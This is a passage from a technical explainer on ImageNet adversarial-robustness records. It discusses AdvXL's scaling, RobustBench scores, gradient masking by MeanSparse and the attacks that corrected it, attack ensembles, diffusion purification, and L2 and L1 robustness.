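The comparison still depends on how long the Swin-L trained, and other papers disagree about that. Wang and colleagues assume 384 million images, or 300 epochs. If it trained for 100 epochs, it used about 1.8 units, and the record network used roughly 36 times as much compute. Wang and colleagues' count also leaves out the compute used to produce any pre-trained weights, and the Swin-L probably started from some.

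Wang and colleagues estimate that training without the shortcuts, using full-size images and strong attacks throughout, would have taken about 20 times as much compute. A simple count, with 256 patches instead of 36 and four passes instead of three, suggests that pre-training would have taken 9 to 10 times as much. By either estimate, the total would exceed 500 units, at least a hundred times the Swin-L's.

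Even with the shortcuts, few academic groups could repeat the experiment. Wang and colleagues say that training networks this large takes thousands of days on a single processor. They thank Google's research programmes and the non-profit Center for AI Safety for computing support.

The AdvXL paper also reports no saturation point, even with the longest training. The step from ViT-H to ViT-g is less encouraging, since it raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points but did not improve clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and its training set. It concludes that further progress needs better algorithms and architectures as well as scale. Nobody has published a comparable curve for ImageNet with enough points to show where the returns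 diminish, and AdvXL's table can't provide one because too many things change at once across its eight rows.

### How much the final 336-pixel stage added

The record network finished its training on larger images than most of the models it beat, so the 11.4-point margin is hard to interpret. The ViT-H results allow a rough estimate of the effect of image size.

ViT-H scored 68.2 percent under PGD before the final stage and 69.8 percent under AutoAttack after it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack gave scores at least 1.6 points lower than PGD, so ViT-H would probably have scored 66.6 percent or less under AutoAttack before the final stage. The stage therefore seems to have added about 3 points or more, and it raised the network's compute only slightly, from 38.6 to 39.6 units.

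Part of that gain probably comes from the image size itself. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L gained 1.7 points when tested on larger images without any further training. (The preprint of AdvXL gives the larger size as 336 pixels, and the conference version as 320.)

With 224-pixel images, ViT-H would lead the Swin-L by about 7 points instead of the published 10.2, so larger images account for about 3 points of the lead. ViT-H leads the ConvNeXt-L, tested at the larger of its image sizes, by 11.6 points. A fairer comparison would train the Swin-L and the ConvNeXt-L for the same five passes through ImageNet-1K at 336 pixels.

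### Could the web images include the test images?

DataComp-1B comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. ImageNet's photographs also came from the web, so DataComp-1B could contain some of its validation photographs or near-copies. Any copies would have had to pass the filtering that reduced 12.8 billion candidate image-text pairs to about 1.3 billion. Wang and colleagues do not report checking for overlap. A network that trained on a test photograph, with perturbations, might classify it more robustly than one it had not seen.

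A later model by some of the same researchers offers indirect evidence. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained ΔCLIP, a robust version of CLIP, on DataComp-1B without fine-tuning it on ImageNet. ΔCLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a text description of each class. They tested it at L-infinity 4/255 on the ImageNet validation images and on ImageNet-V2, a newer set that other researchers collected using the original procedure. They ran the same tests on TeCoA and FARE, two robust models made by adversarially fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet.

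| Model | Clean, ImageNet | Robust, ImageNet | Robust, ImageNet-V2 | Drop in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔCLIP-H/14 | 74.8 | 60.0 | 49.4 | 10.6 |
| TeCoA, radius 4/255 in training | 74.9 | 42.5 | 30.6 | 11.9 |
| FARE, radius 4/255 in training | 70.8 | 35.4 | 23.3 | 12.1 |

ΔCLIP's robust accuracy fell slightly less on the newer set than the other models' did, which suggests that copies of the original test photographs in its training data did not account for much of its score. This evidence is weak, because OpenAI's CLIP had also trained on web pictures and could have seen copies too. Checking the training pictures for copies of the 5,000 test images would settle the question.

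ΔCLIP also gives an idea of how much robustness comes from web pictures alone. It scored 60.0 percent, close to the Swin-L, without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. AdvXL's ViT-H, which has the same architecture, pre-training dataset and final image size, reached 69.8 percent. The recipes also differ in other ways, since ΔCLIP trained on a mixture of original and machine-written captions and against attacks of up to four steps. Still, the gap of almost 10 points suggests that fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K contributes a good deal to the record.

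### A record outside the leaderboard

RobustBench's model list included neither AdvXL network in May 2026, more than two years after the preprint. At 71.0 percent, ViT-g would lead the list by more than 11 points.

A plain vision transformer meets all three of RobustBench's admission conditions, so the rules do not seem to be the obstacle. Wang and colleagues have published the weights of both networks and the script that runs AutoAttack on them. RobustBench also accepts networks that need images of an unusual size and lets developers choose their own licence.

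Croce and colleagues don't say why AdvXL is missing from the list, but they do explain that to add a model, someone has to open a request on the project's GitHub page and supply the results. Most likely, nobody has done this for AdvXL. The 71.0 percent figure comes from Wang and colleagues' own test, and the list's maintainers have not confirmed it.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) used the published weights in a search for robust image encoders to build into chatbots that can describe pictures. They fitted a linear conversion from each encoder's output to that of the ordinary CLIP, then attacked the result with ten steps of PGD at a radius of 1/255. AdvXL's two networks stayed accurate on a range of datasets, while networks trained only on ImageNet, including a ConvNeXt-L, did much worse.

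Malik and colleagues then built AdvXL's encoders into LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. Under strong attacks, its answers were on average 11.7 percentage points more accurate than with earlier robust encoders that had to stay close to CLIP. These results make it unlikely that the published networks only appear robust because of one test script. But they come from other tasks, so they cannot confirm the 71.0 percent figure.

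### A slightly higher figure from synthetic images

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) now hold the highest published score, 71.54 percent, with *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They also used a larger network and training set, but their extra images came from an image generator instead of the web. Earlier attempts to use synthetic images for ImageNet had brought only limited improvements.

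Wu and colleagues found that the loss oscillated during large-scale training, which led the networks to overfit the training images. They credit their result to addressing this problem and to using more synthetic data and larger networks.

Their score is too close to AdvXL's to establish which network is more robust. If both scores come from the same 5,000 images at 4/255, the lead is 27 images. By the paired test described earlier, a lead that small would be statistically significant only if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 190 images, which is unlikely for networks trained so differently. The result matters more as a sign that a second group has passed 70 percent with a different method. Like AdvXL, the network was absent from RobustBench's list in May 2026.

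Synthetic training images can also create an overlap problem, because an image generator learns from real photographs and can produce pictures that closely resemble some in a test set. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) examines whether this similarity gives some leaderboard entries a hidden advantage. The concern is greatest for CIFAR-10, whose leading network also trained on synthetic images, but it also applies to an ImageNet record that depends on them.

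## Do the reported scores hold up under stronger attacks?

Under stronger attacks, most scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks fall by about one percentage point or less. The large corrections have been to the scores of networks with an added component that disrupts the attack's gradients. The clearest case on ImageNet is MeanSparse, an operation that its developers added to Liu, Dong and colleagues' Swin-L. The modified network scored 62.12 percent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues' model tables now list its best known robust accuracy as 58.92 percent, below the original Swin-L's 59.56 percent.

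AutoAttack had left 3,106 of the 5,000 test photographs correctly classified, and the corrected score corresponds to 2,946. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 160 photographs.

### How MeanSparse misled AutoAttack

Each layer of a network represents an image as a set of numbers called features. Over many photographs, each feature varies around an average. MeanSparse leaves large deviations from the average alone and removes small ones. For a feature value a, with average μ and threshold τ, it computes

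s(a) = μ if |a − μ| ≤ τ, and s(a) = a otherwise

The developers insert this operation next to the network's activation functions after adversarial training. They reasoned that small variations around the average contribute little to recognising an object but help an attacker, whose perturbation consists of many small changes.

Suppose the average is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.10. A feature value of 0.58 becomes 0.50, and so does 0.59. Because the output doesn't change between them, the gradient through this feature is zero, and the attack can't use it to tell that pushing further would help. But 0.61 passes through unchanged, so the output jumps from 0.50 to 0.61, which the attacker could have used. Rounding the input masks gradients in the same way, but here the masking happens inside the network.

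Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the technique that attackers use against rounding, also works here. The attack runs the real network, including MeanSparse, to get its output, but replaces s with a smoother function when it computes the gradient. The simplest replacement for s(a) is a itself, which has a gradient of 1 everywhere. The attack then keeps pushing the feature from 0.58 towards 0.61 and reaches the jump. The approximate gradient can't produce false successes, because the attack still has to make the real network give a wrong label.

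RobustBench attributes the corrected scores of two MeanSparse networks on its CIFAR-10 list, and a third on its CIFAR-100 list, to both versions of APGD with BPDA. The table compares these three networks with the Swin-L, in percent.

| Dataset | Original network | Original's best known score | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
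| CIFAR-10 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 59.56 | 62.12 | 58.92 |

In their tables, Croce and colleagues do not name the attack behind the ImageNet correction. It was probably APGD with BPDA as well, since the operation is the same and the score fell by a similar amount.

MeanSparse seemed to add one to three points in all four cases, but the corrected scores are lower than the original networks' scores. The same is true of a ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet, which scores 58.22 percent with MeanSparse and 58.48 percent without it. MeanSparse may make networks somewhat less robust, because it turns a small change in a feature near the threshold into a much larger one. But evaluators also ran extra attacks on the modified networks, and the same attacks might slightly lower the original networks' scores too.

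RobustBench's automatic warning did not catch the problem and does not appear on either MeanSparse entry in the CIFAR-10 list. The warning depends on Square Attack finding adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks missed. Square Attack is normally much weaker than those attacks, which still worked fairly well on MeanSparse, so it had little chance of finding any. The warning is therefore better at catching defences that make gradients nearly useless than ones that make them slightly less useful.

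Croce and colleagues invite outside evaluations partly because developers might adapt their defences to AutoAttack. With MeanSparse, this could happen even by accident. Its threshold is adjustable, and a developer who picks the value with the best AutoAttack score may be picking the one at which AutoAttack misses the most adversarial examples.

Uncorrected scores can also stay in use long after the correction. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still called the larger MeanSparse network the most robust model on CIFAR-10, citing its AutoAttack score of 75.28 percent.

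### How much do ordinary adversarially trained networks lose?

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, 16 entries have a best known score below their AutoAttack score. Eleven of them are adversarially trained networks without an added component. Their developers also tested them with an attack called MultiTargeted, which lowered their scores by 0.01 to 0.13 points.

The other five are the two MeanSparse networks, the Stable Neural ODE, the k-Winners-Take-All network and MixedNUTS, which combines two classifiers. They lost between 0.37 and 11.1 points. The difference between the two groups suggests that AutoAttack is nearly as strong as current attacks get against ordinary networks, but much less reliable when a defence changes how the network computes its output.

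A proof shows that the AutoAttack score is nearly exact for one small CIFAR-10 network trained to be easy to verify. The network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64 percent and its certified accuracy is 32.24 percent, so no future attack could lower the score by more than 0.40 points. Nobody has a proof that tight for the leading ImageNet networks, so their scores have to be tested with stronger attacks.

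The most direct test on ImageNet comes from Liu, Peng and Tang's *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). They examined whether a program could choose a better set of attacks than the four Croce and Hein picked by hand. Their method, AutoAE, starts from a pool of 11 attacks, including both versions of APGD, FAB, MultiTargeted and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

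AutoAE builds a set of attacks as follows.

1. Start with an empty set.
2. For every attack a in the pool and several possible numbers of steps t, calculate how many additional images the set would break if it included a with t steps.
3. Add the combination with the largest gain per step.
4. Repeat until no addition helps or the set would exceed 1,000 steps in total.
5. Remove any attack that also appears in the set with more steps.

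If Q(A) is the share of images that the set A breaks, step 3 chooses the pair (a, t) that maximises

( Q(A + (a, t)) − Q(A) ) / t

The rule favours attacks that break images the set does not already break, even if other attacks break more images overall. Liu, Peng and Tang prove that the resulting set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best success rate possible for any set from the same pool in the same number of steps. The guarantee covers only the network and images that AutoAE used to build the set.

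They built the set of four L-infinity attacks using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and an old network that ranked 49th on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. They then ran it, without adjusting it further, on the five networks that led the ImageNet leaderboard in January 2022. The table shows the results on RobustBench's 5,000 images at 4/255.

| Network | AutoAttack | AutoAE | Difference in images |
|---|---|---|---|
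| WideResNet-50-2, Salman and colleagues | 38.14 | 37.96 | 9 |
| ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | 34.96 | 34.36 | 30 |
| ResNet-50, Engstrom and colleagues | 29.22 | 28.86 | 18 |
| ResNet-50, Wong and colleagues | 26.24 | 24.80 | 72 |
| ResNet-18, Salman and colleagues | 25.32 | 25.00 | 16 |

AutoAE gave a lower score than AutoAttack for all five networks, by 0.6 points on average. The difference involves no sampling error, because both tests used the same images and each successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that image. AutoAE may have missed some images that AutoAttack breaks, so counting an image as lost if either test breaks it would give a score equal to or lower than AutoAE's.

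Wong and colleagues' network lost by far the most accuracy. Its one-step training might explain the larger drop, but one network is not enough to show this. Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT networks also had one-step training, so they would be a useful test of this explanation.

Networks lost more accuracy on ImageNet than on the smaller datasets. The 20 CIFAR-10 networks that Liu, Peng and Tang tested under L-infinity lost 0.08 points on average, and none lost more than 0.46. AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at only nine wrong classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only a small share of the 999 on ImageNet. This could explain the larger losses, but the CIFAR-100 results count against it. AutoAttack targets only nine of the 99 wrong classes there, yet the five networks tested lost at most 0.07 points.

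Two other results from the same study are harder to accept without replication. The robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 perturbations fell from 67.68 to 64.40 percent, although none of the other 14 networks in that group lost more than 0.10 points. Liu, Peng and Tang also had AutoAE build a set of attacks specifically for the CIFAR-10 network ranked first at the time. They report that its robust accuracy was 46.3 percent under these attacks, compared with 66.53 percent under their general set.

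It is hard to see how the tailored set could break another 20 percent of the images, because it came from the same 11 attacks with the same limit of 1,000 steps, and the general set already included the strongest of those attacks. If the second figure is nevertheless right, attacks tailored to a single network could undermine many scores on the leaderboard. RobustBench still lists this network at 66.56 percent.

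### Choosing a better target class

A targeted attack can fail on an image even though a different target class would have worked. AutoAttack targets the classes with the highest logits on the original image, but the class with the second-highest logit is not always the easiest to make the model predict.

MALT, an attack that Melamed and colleagues published in 2024, also takes the gradient into account. Suppose the correct class leads class A by 2 and class B by 3, so AutoAttack ranks A first. If the gap to A shrinks at a constant rate of 10 per unit of perturbation, and the gap to B at 30, the attacker needs a perturbation of 2/10 = 0.2 to reach A but only 3/30 = 0.1 to reach B. MALT ranks classes by this kind of estimate and then runs APGD against the top-ranked ones.

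The estimate assumes that the network behaves almost linearly over the distance an attack covers, much as Goodfellow and colleagues argued. It should matter most on datasets with many classes, where AutoAttack leaves most classes untried. But MALT lowered the top CIFAR-100 score by only one image. On ImageNet, no accepted evaluation has lowered the AutoAttack score of Liu, Dong and colleagues' Swin-L.

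### What small losses mean for the ranking

A stronger attack changes the order of two networks only if it lowers the first one's score by more than the second one's, and the difference exceeds the gap between them. If two networks have scores r₁ and r₂ under AutoAttack and lose d₁ and d₂ under the stronger attack, the order changes when

d₁ − d₂ > r₁ − r₂

Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50 correctly classifies 46 more images than Salman and colleagues' much smaller ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, but 10 fewer under AutoAE.

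RobustBench's tables still rank the ResNet-50 higher because they list both networks at their AutoAttack scores. The "best known" column can therefore omit lower published scores, so readers who need the lowest one for a particular network have to search the literature.

The drops in accuracy under stronger attack differ by up to 1.26 points across the five ImageNet networks, or by up to 0.42 without Wong and colleagues' network. Even 0.42 points is more than three times the 0.12-point gap between the two Swin-L networks at the top of the leaderboard. The five highest-ranked networks are all within 1.2 points of each other, so a stronger attack could plausibly change their order. Their accuracy may fall by more similar amounts than the older networks' did, though, since four of the five are Swin-Ls or include one.

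Stronger attacks are much less likely to erase larger gaps. Liu, Dong and colleagues' Swin-L leads the 2020 record by 21 points. To cancel that lead, an attack would have to break more than 1,000 additional images on the Swin-L and none on the 2020 model. AutoAE broke at most 72 additional images on any ImageNet network tested. The same reasoning supports the rise from 60 to 71 percent, although AutoAE's ImageNet tests covered only convolutional networks from 2019 and 2020. Running AutoAE on the Swin-L and on AdvXL's published weights would test these gaps more directly.

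### Are AutoAttack's perturbations too easy to detect?

Lorenz and colleagues accept the scores but question whether they measure anything useful. Their 2021 paper, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, focuses on RobustBench's best-known test, which uses CIFAR-10 and perturbations of up to 8/255. They argue that AutoAttack's perturbations at this size are so strong that simple programs can detect them, and that results on small images don't carry over to larger ones. If a system can recognise an attacked image and refuse to classify it, the label the classifier would have given matters less.

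One reply is that attackers can adapt to a detector as they adapt to a classifier. AutoAttack tries only to change the label and makes no effort to avoid detection. If an attacker knows about the detector, the task becomes finding a perturbation δ within the radius for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y and D(x + δ) < c

where D is the detector's suspicion score and c is the level at which it raises an alarm. When the detector is a neural network, the attacker can add its score to the loss and follow the combined gradient. A high detection rate against AutoAttack therefore says little about an attacker who is trying to avoid detection.

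Adding a detector could still help, because the attacker has fewer perturbations to choose from when they must evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. Measuring how much it helps requires attacking the classifier and detector together. The score should also count false alarms, because a detector that rejects 5 percent of ordinary photographs makes the system less useful.

The other reply is that ImageNet tests use a limit of 4/255, half that used for CIFAR-10. The lower limit makes each change less visible, but it doesn't settle the argument about detection, because a detector also has more evidence to use in an ImageNet photograph. At 224 by 224 pixels, the photograph has 49 times as many colour values as a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image.

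In a rough calculation, if a detector looks for a known pattern of strength ε in n values with independent noise, combining all the values gives a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to ε√n. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet halves ε but multiplies √n by 7, so the pattern becomes 3.5 times easier to detect. The exact figure means little, because neighbouring pixels in real photographs are not independent and a detector doesn't know the exact pattern. But the calculation supports Lorenz and colleagues' point that image size matters, even at the smaller radius.

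This criticism concerns how the scores are applied and does not make them wrong. The scores do not measure whether a system with other protections would detect the attack.

### Defences that the leaderboard excludes

The best-known defence outside RobustBench is *diffusion purification*, which tries to remove the perturbation before classifying the image. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones.

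The defence first adds random noise to the image:

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

Here x is the possibly altered photograph, η is standard Gaussian noise, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the photograph remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise over many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

With α = 0.99, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps. An attacker at 4/255 can change each value by at most 4 steps. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation so that the diffusion model, which has learned what natural photographs look like, can restore the picture without it. The approach is attractive because it can protect an existing classifier without adversarial training.

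RobustBench excludes diffusion-based purification because the noise makes the output random. An attacker also has to compute gradients through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Many evaluations have therefore used approximate gradients, and a poor approximation weakens the attack and raises the measured robust accuracy.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu prove that a gradient-based attack on the whole system effectively targets the diffusion model instead of the classifier. The diffusion model is itself a neural network whose output the attacker can influence, and under attack it produces a "purified" image that the classifier mislabels. They therefore reject the assumption that the diffusion model reliably returns an altered image to the range of natural photographs. They attribute the defence's apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients and flawed test procedures.

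The randomness makes the choice of test procedure especially important. Suppose the system labels an altered image correctly in 80 percent of runs. A test that runs the image once will usually count it as robust, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one wrong label.

The defender can classify several purified copies and take a majority vote, which makes the attacker less likely to succeed by luck but multiplies the computing time. With or without a vote, a report should state how many attempts the attacker gets.

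A purification score from a single run with approximate gradients is not comparable with the 59.68 percent at the top of the leaderboard or AdvXL's 71.0 percent. Certificates, which are available for some randomised defences, avoid this problem because they do not depend on any attack.

### Measuring something other than the worst case

Since no attack can search the whole permitted region, some researchers have proposed measures that are easier to estimate. PRBench, a benchmark from 2025, uses *probabilistic robustness*, which is the chance that a network still gives the correct label after a random perturbation:

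PR(x) = the probability that f(x + δ) = y, with δ drawn at random from a stated distribution

Accuracy under random perturbations can be measured without gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate it. A tester draws many random perturbations of a photograph and counts the network's mistakes. If 3,000 perturbations cause none, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the network's true error rate on random perturbations of that photograph is below 0.1 percent. The same method works for networks that round their inputs.

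Random perturbations, however, are far less harmful than optimised ones. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example, the optimised perturbation shifted the total by 2,361 times the average size of a weight. If the changes have the same size but random signs, and the weights are all about equally large, the typical shift is only 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6, times that average. An ordinary ResNet-50 could therefore score close to its clean accuracy on this measure, although its robust accuracy is zero.

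Probabilistic robustness suits applications where disturbances come from a camera or the weather, provided the chosen distribution resembles those disturbances. The ImageNet records are meant to measure accuracy when someone deliberately searches for a harmful change, which probabilistic robustness doesn't measure.

Another approach is to study the gradient on unaltered photographs. Let m(x) be the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the wrong classes. If the network were linear near x, the smallest harmful L-infinity perturbation would have a radius of

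m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₁

A network with a large gap and a small gradient should be hard to attack. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* studies this connection. Researchers can also examine the gradient's structure, such as whether it is concentrated on the edges of objects or scattered across the image like noise.

These measures take much less computation than AutoAttack and may help explain why one network is more robust than another. They are less suitable for ranking defences, because a component that hides gradients distorts any gradient-based measure. MeanSparse sets some of the gradient's contributions to zero, which could make the formula overestimate the safe radius, just as it led AutoAttack to overestimate the Swin-L's robust accuracy.

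## What is the record under L2 perturbations, and how much can be proved?

ImageNet has no official L2 record. RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, ranks ImageNet models only under L-infinity perturbations and ordinary image damage such as blur, and its L2 ranking uses CIFAR-10. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of ImageNet networks, the ViT-g that scored 71.0 percent under L-infinity also has the highest L2 score, 70.4 percent at radius 2, although its developers never trained it against L2 attacks.

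Proofs reach much less far. A 2022 method certifies 29.5 percent of images at the same radius, for a different classifier.

### Radii of 0.5, 2 and 3

No leaderboard sets the radius, so researchers choose their own. An L2 perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224-pixel image, changes each value by a third of a brightness step. Length 2 changes each by 1.3 steps, and length 3 by 2.0. RobustBench also uses 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but those images have only 3,072 values, so the same length changes each value by 2.3 steps.

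Scores at different radii can't be compared. A ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues trained against L2 attacks scored 40.5 percent at radius 2 in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) and 28.3 percent at radius 3 in the AutoAttack study. Its clean accuracy also differed between the two tests, at 58.7 and 55.3 percent respectively, so the radius may not explain the whole gap.

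L1 scores have the same problem. The small transformer XCiT-S, trained against L-infinity attacks, scores 22.7 percent at L1 radius 75 and 2.7 percent at radius 255.

PGD needs two changes to work under L2. It moves in the direction of the gradient itself instead of the gradient's signs, and it shortens the perturbation whenever its length exceeds ε:

z = δ + α · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂

new δ = z · min(1, ε / ‖z‖₂)

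Each step of an L-infinity attack changes every colour value by the same amount, whereas an L2 step changes values with a larger gradient more. The L2 attacker therefore puts more of the allowed perturbation where it most increases the model's loss.

### Networks trained against L2 attacks

Engstrom and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 at radius 3 and reported a robust accuracy of 35.09 percent at that radius. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images and measured 28.3 percent, with a margin of error of about 2.8 points because of the small sample. On its own, APGD with the targeted loss also lowered accuracy to 28.3 percent, compared with 31.5 percent for APGD with cross-entropy loss and 46.6 percent for Square Attack.

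Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained ResNet-50s at nine L2 radii from 0.01 to 5 for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). Their radius-3 network has a clean accuracy of 62.83 percent, higher than that of Engstrom and colleagues' network in either test. This is little evidence of its robustness, because clean accuracy only sets an upper limit on robust accuracy. RobustBench lists only the L-infinity models from this study.

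A ResNet-50 is more robust when it is trained against the same norm used to attack it. At L2 radius 2, Engstrom and colleagues' L2-trained network scores 40.5 percent and their L-infinity-trained network scores 17.7 percent. At L-infinity radius 4/255, the L2-trained network scores 25.0 percent and the L-infinity-trained network scores 29.8 percent.

### Networks trained only against L-infinity attacks

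Newer networks score higher than both of those ResNets under L2 without being trained on L2 perturbations. The table combines AutoAttack results from Singh et al. and Wang et al., ordered by L-infinity score.

| Network | Trained by | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, radius 2 | L1, radius 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | Salman and colleagues | 68.8 | 38.1 | 22.1 | 4.5 |
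| XCiT-L12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 73.8 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 23.7 |
| RobArch-L | Peng and colleagues | 73.5 | 48.9 | 39.5 | 14.7 |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 76.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | 76.2 | 56.2 | 47.9 | 23.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 75.2 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 23.6 |
| ViT-H | Wang and colleagues | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
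| ViT-g | Wang and colleagues | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

Networks that are more robust under one of the three norms tend to be more robust under the others, but a network's L-infinity score is a poor predictor of its L2 score. RobArch-L scores 1.3 points higher than XCiT-L12 under L-infinity but 9.9 points lower under L2. The ViT-B scores 1.6 points lower than the ConvNeXt-B under L-infinity but 6.9 points higher under L2.

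The contrast is even sharper between two small networks that Bai and colleagues trained for the same number of epochs, with the same number of attack steps. Their ResNet-50 and ViT-S score 35.5 and 36.6 percent under L-infinity, but 18.2 and 41.4 percent under L2, and 3.9 and 21.8 percent under L1. Bai and colleagues had argued that transformers and ResNets of similar size are about equally robust if trained alike, but these results support that only for L-infinity.

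Wang and colleagues report an L2 lead of 14.2 points over Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L on enlarged images. Wang and colleagues' comparison omits the ViT-B with a convolutional stem, which scored 56.3 percent at the normal 224 pixels with less than half as many parameters as the ConvNeXt-L. The ViT-g leads the ViT-B by 14.1 points, but its larger images probably account for part of that. If larger images raised the ViT-B's score by 9.2 points, as they did the ConvNeXt-L's, the lead would shrink to about 5 points.

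### Why L2 robustness varies so much

Much of the variation comes from the first layers of the network. Singh and colleagues tracked L2 and L1 scores for ConvNeXt-T, with and without the convolutional stem, as they improved their training recipe.

| Training | L2, standard input layer | L2, convolutional stem | L1, standard input layer | L1, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recipe | 28.9 | 40.2 | 8.8 | 18.6 |
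| Ordinarily trained initial weights | 42.4 | 42.4 | 18.9 | 19.7 |
| Heavy augmentation as well | 38.1 | 47.8 | 14.9 | 24.6 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 38.0 | 48.4 | 14.9 | 24.5 |

With the full recipe, the stem adds about 10 points under each of these norms and only 0.9 under L-infinity.

Heavy augmentation raised the L-infinity scores of both versions by about 5 points. It also raised the L2 score of the network with the stem by 5.4 points, but it lowered the L2 score of the network without the stem by 4.3 points, a loss that L-infinity tests alone would not have revealed.

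Smaller filters in the stem also seemed to help. When Singh and colleagues shrank the first layer's filters from 7 by 7 pixels to 5 by 5 and then 3 by 3, L2 accuracy rose from 38.8 to 44.2 and 47.8 percent. But those stems started from random weights. The difference between the two smaller versions almost disappeared after ordinary training, so some of the effect may come from how easily a stem trains.

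The benefit is also smaller in some other networks. For ConvNeXt-B, the stem raised accuracy under L2 by 1.5 points after 50 epochs. In InternImage, a network designed with a convolutional stem, replacing the stem with separate patches lowered it by 1.3 points. Singh and colleagues say they don't know why the stem helps so much with norms the network never trained against.

### What robustness under one norm implies about another

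Robustness at L-infinity 4/255 guarantees very little under L2. An L2 perturbation is certain to stay within the L-infinity limit only if its length is at most 4/255, or about 0.016. A radius of 2 is 127.5 times as large. An attacker with that radius can change four colour values from minimum to maximum, which no L-infinity attack in training did. The high L2 scores therefore show that the networks learned more robustness than their training required.

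Robustness under L-infinity and L1 *together* does imply L2 robustness, at least for a linear classifier. Let w be the weights that separate the correct class from a rival, and m the margin by which the correct class leads. An L-infinity attacker with radius ε∞ can reduce the margin by at most ε∞ · ‖w‖₁. An L1 attacker with radius ε₁ can reduce it by at most ε₁ · ‖w‖∞. If both attacks fail, then

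‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁ · ‖w‖∞ < m² / (ε∞ · ε₁)

An L2 attacker with radius ε₂ can reduce the margin by at most ε₂ · ‖w‖₂, so the classifier is also safe up to

ε₂ = √(ε∞ · ε₁)

With ε∞ = 4/255 and ε₁ = 255, this comes to exactly 2. Croce and Hein prove a more precise version and use it to justify a training method that takes little compute. For each batch, it runs either an L-infinity or an L1 attack, never an L2 attack, choosing more often whichever currently succeeds more. They applied it for a single epoch to networks that already resisted attacks in one norm, and tested the results with AutoAttack's two versions of APGD.

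| Network | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, radius 2 | L1, radius 255 | All three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 62.9 | 29.8 | 17.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same after one more epoch | 58.0 | 27.3 | 41.1 | 24.0 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 58.7 | 25.0 | 40.5 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| The same after one more epoch | 56.7 | 26.7 | 41.0 | 25.4 | 23.1 |
| XCiT-S, L-infinity training | 72.8 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
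| The same after one more epoch | 68.0 | 36.4 | 51.3 | 28.4 | 26.7 |

The L-infinity-trained ResNet-50's accuracy under L2 attacks rose from 17.7 to 41.1 percent, matching that of the network trained against L2 attacks from the start. This is what the linear argument predicts, although that argument doesn't cover deep networks.

The last column counts an image only if the network resists the attacks under every norm. This combined score can't exceed the lowest of the other three, and it is the relevant figure if an attacker can choose the norm. For the XCiT-S it was 2.7 percent before the extra epoch, although the network scored over 40 percent under both L-infinity and L2. Wang and colleagues' table gives no combined score for the ViT-g, but it can't exceed the L1 score of 46.7 percent, and it would be lower still at L1 radius 255.

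Transfer scores also don't measure how robust a network could become with direct training. Croce and Hein trained the XCiT-S for one epoch against L2 attacks alone, which raised its L2 score from 45.3 to 51.4 percent but lowered its L-infinity score from 41.7 to 35.9 percent. The ViT-g might also gain from such training, so its L2 score of 70.4 percent is not a good estimate of what a network of its size could reach.

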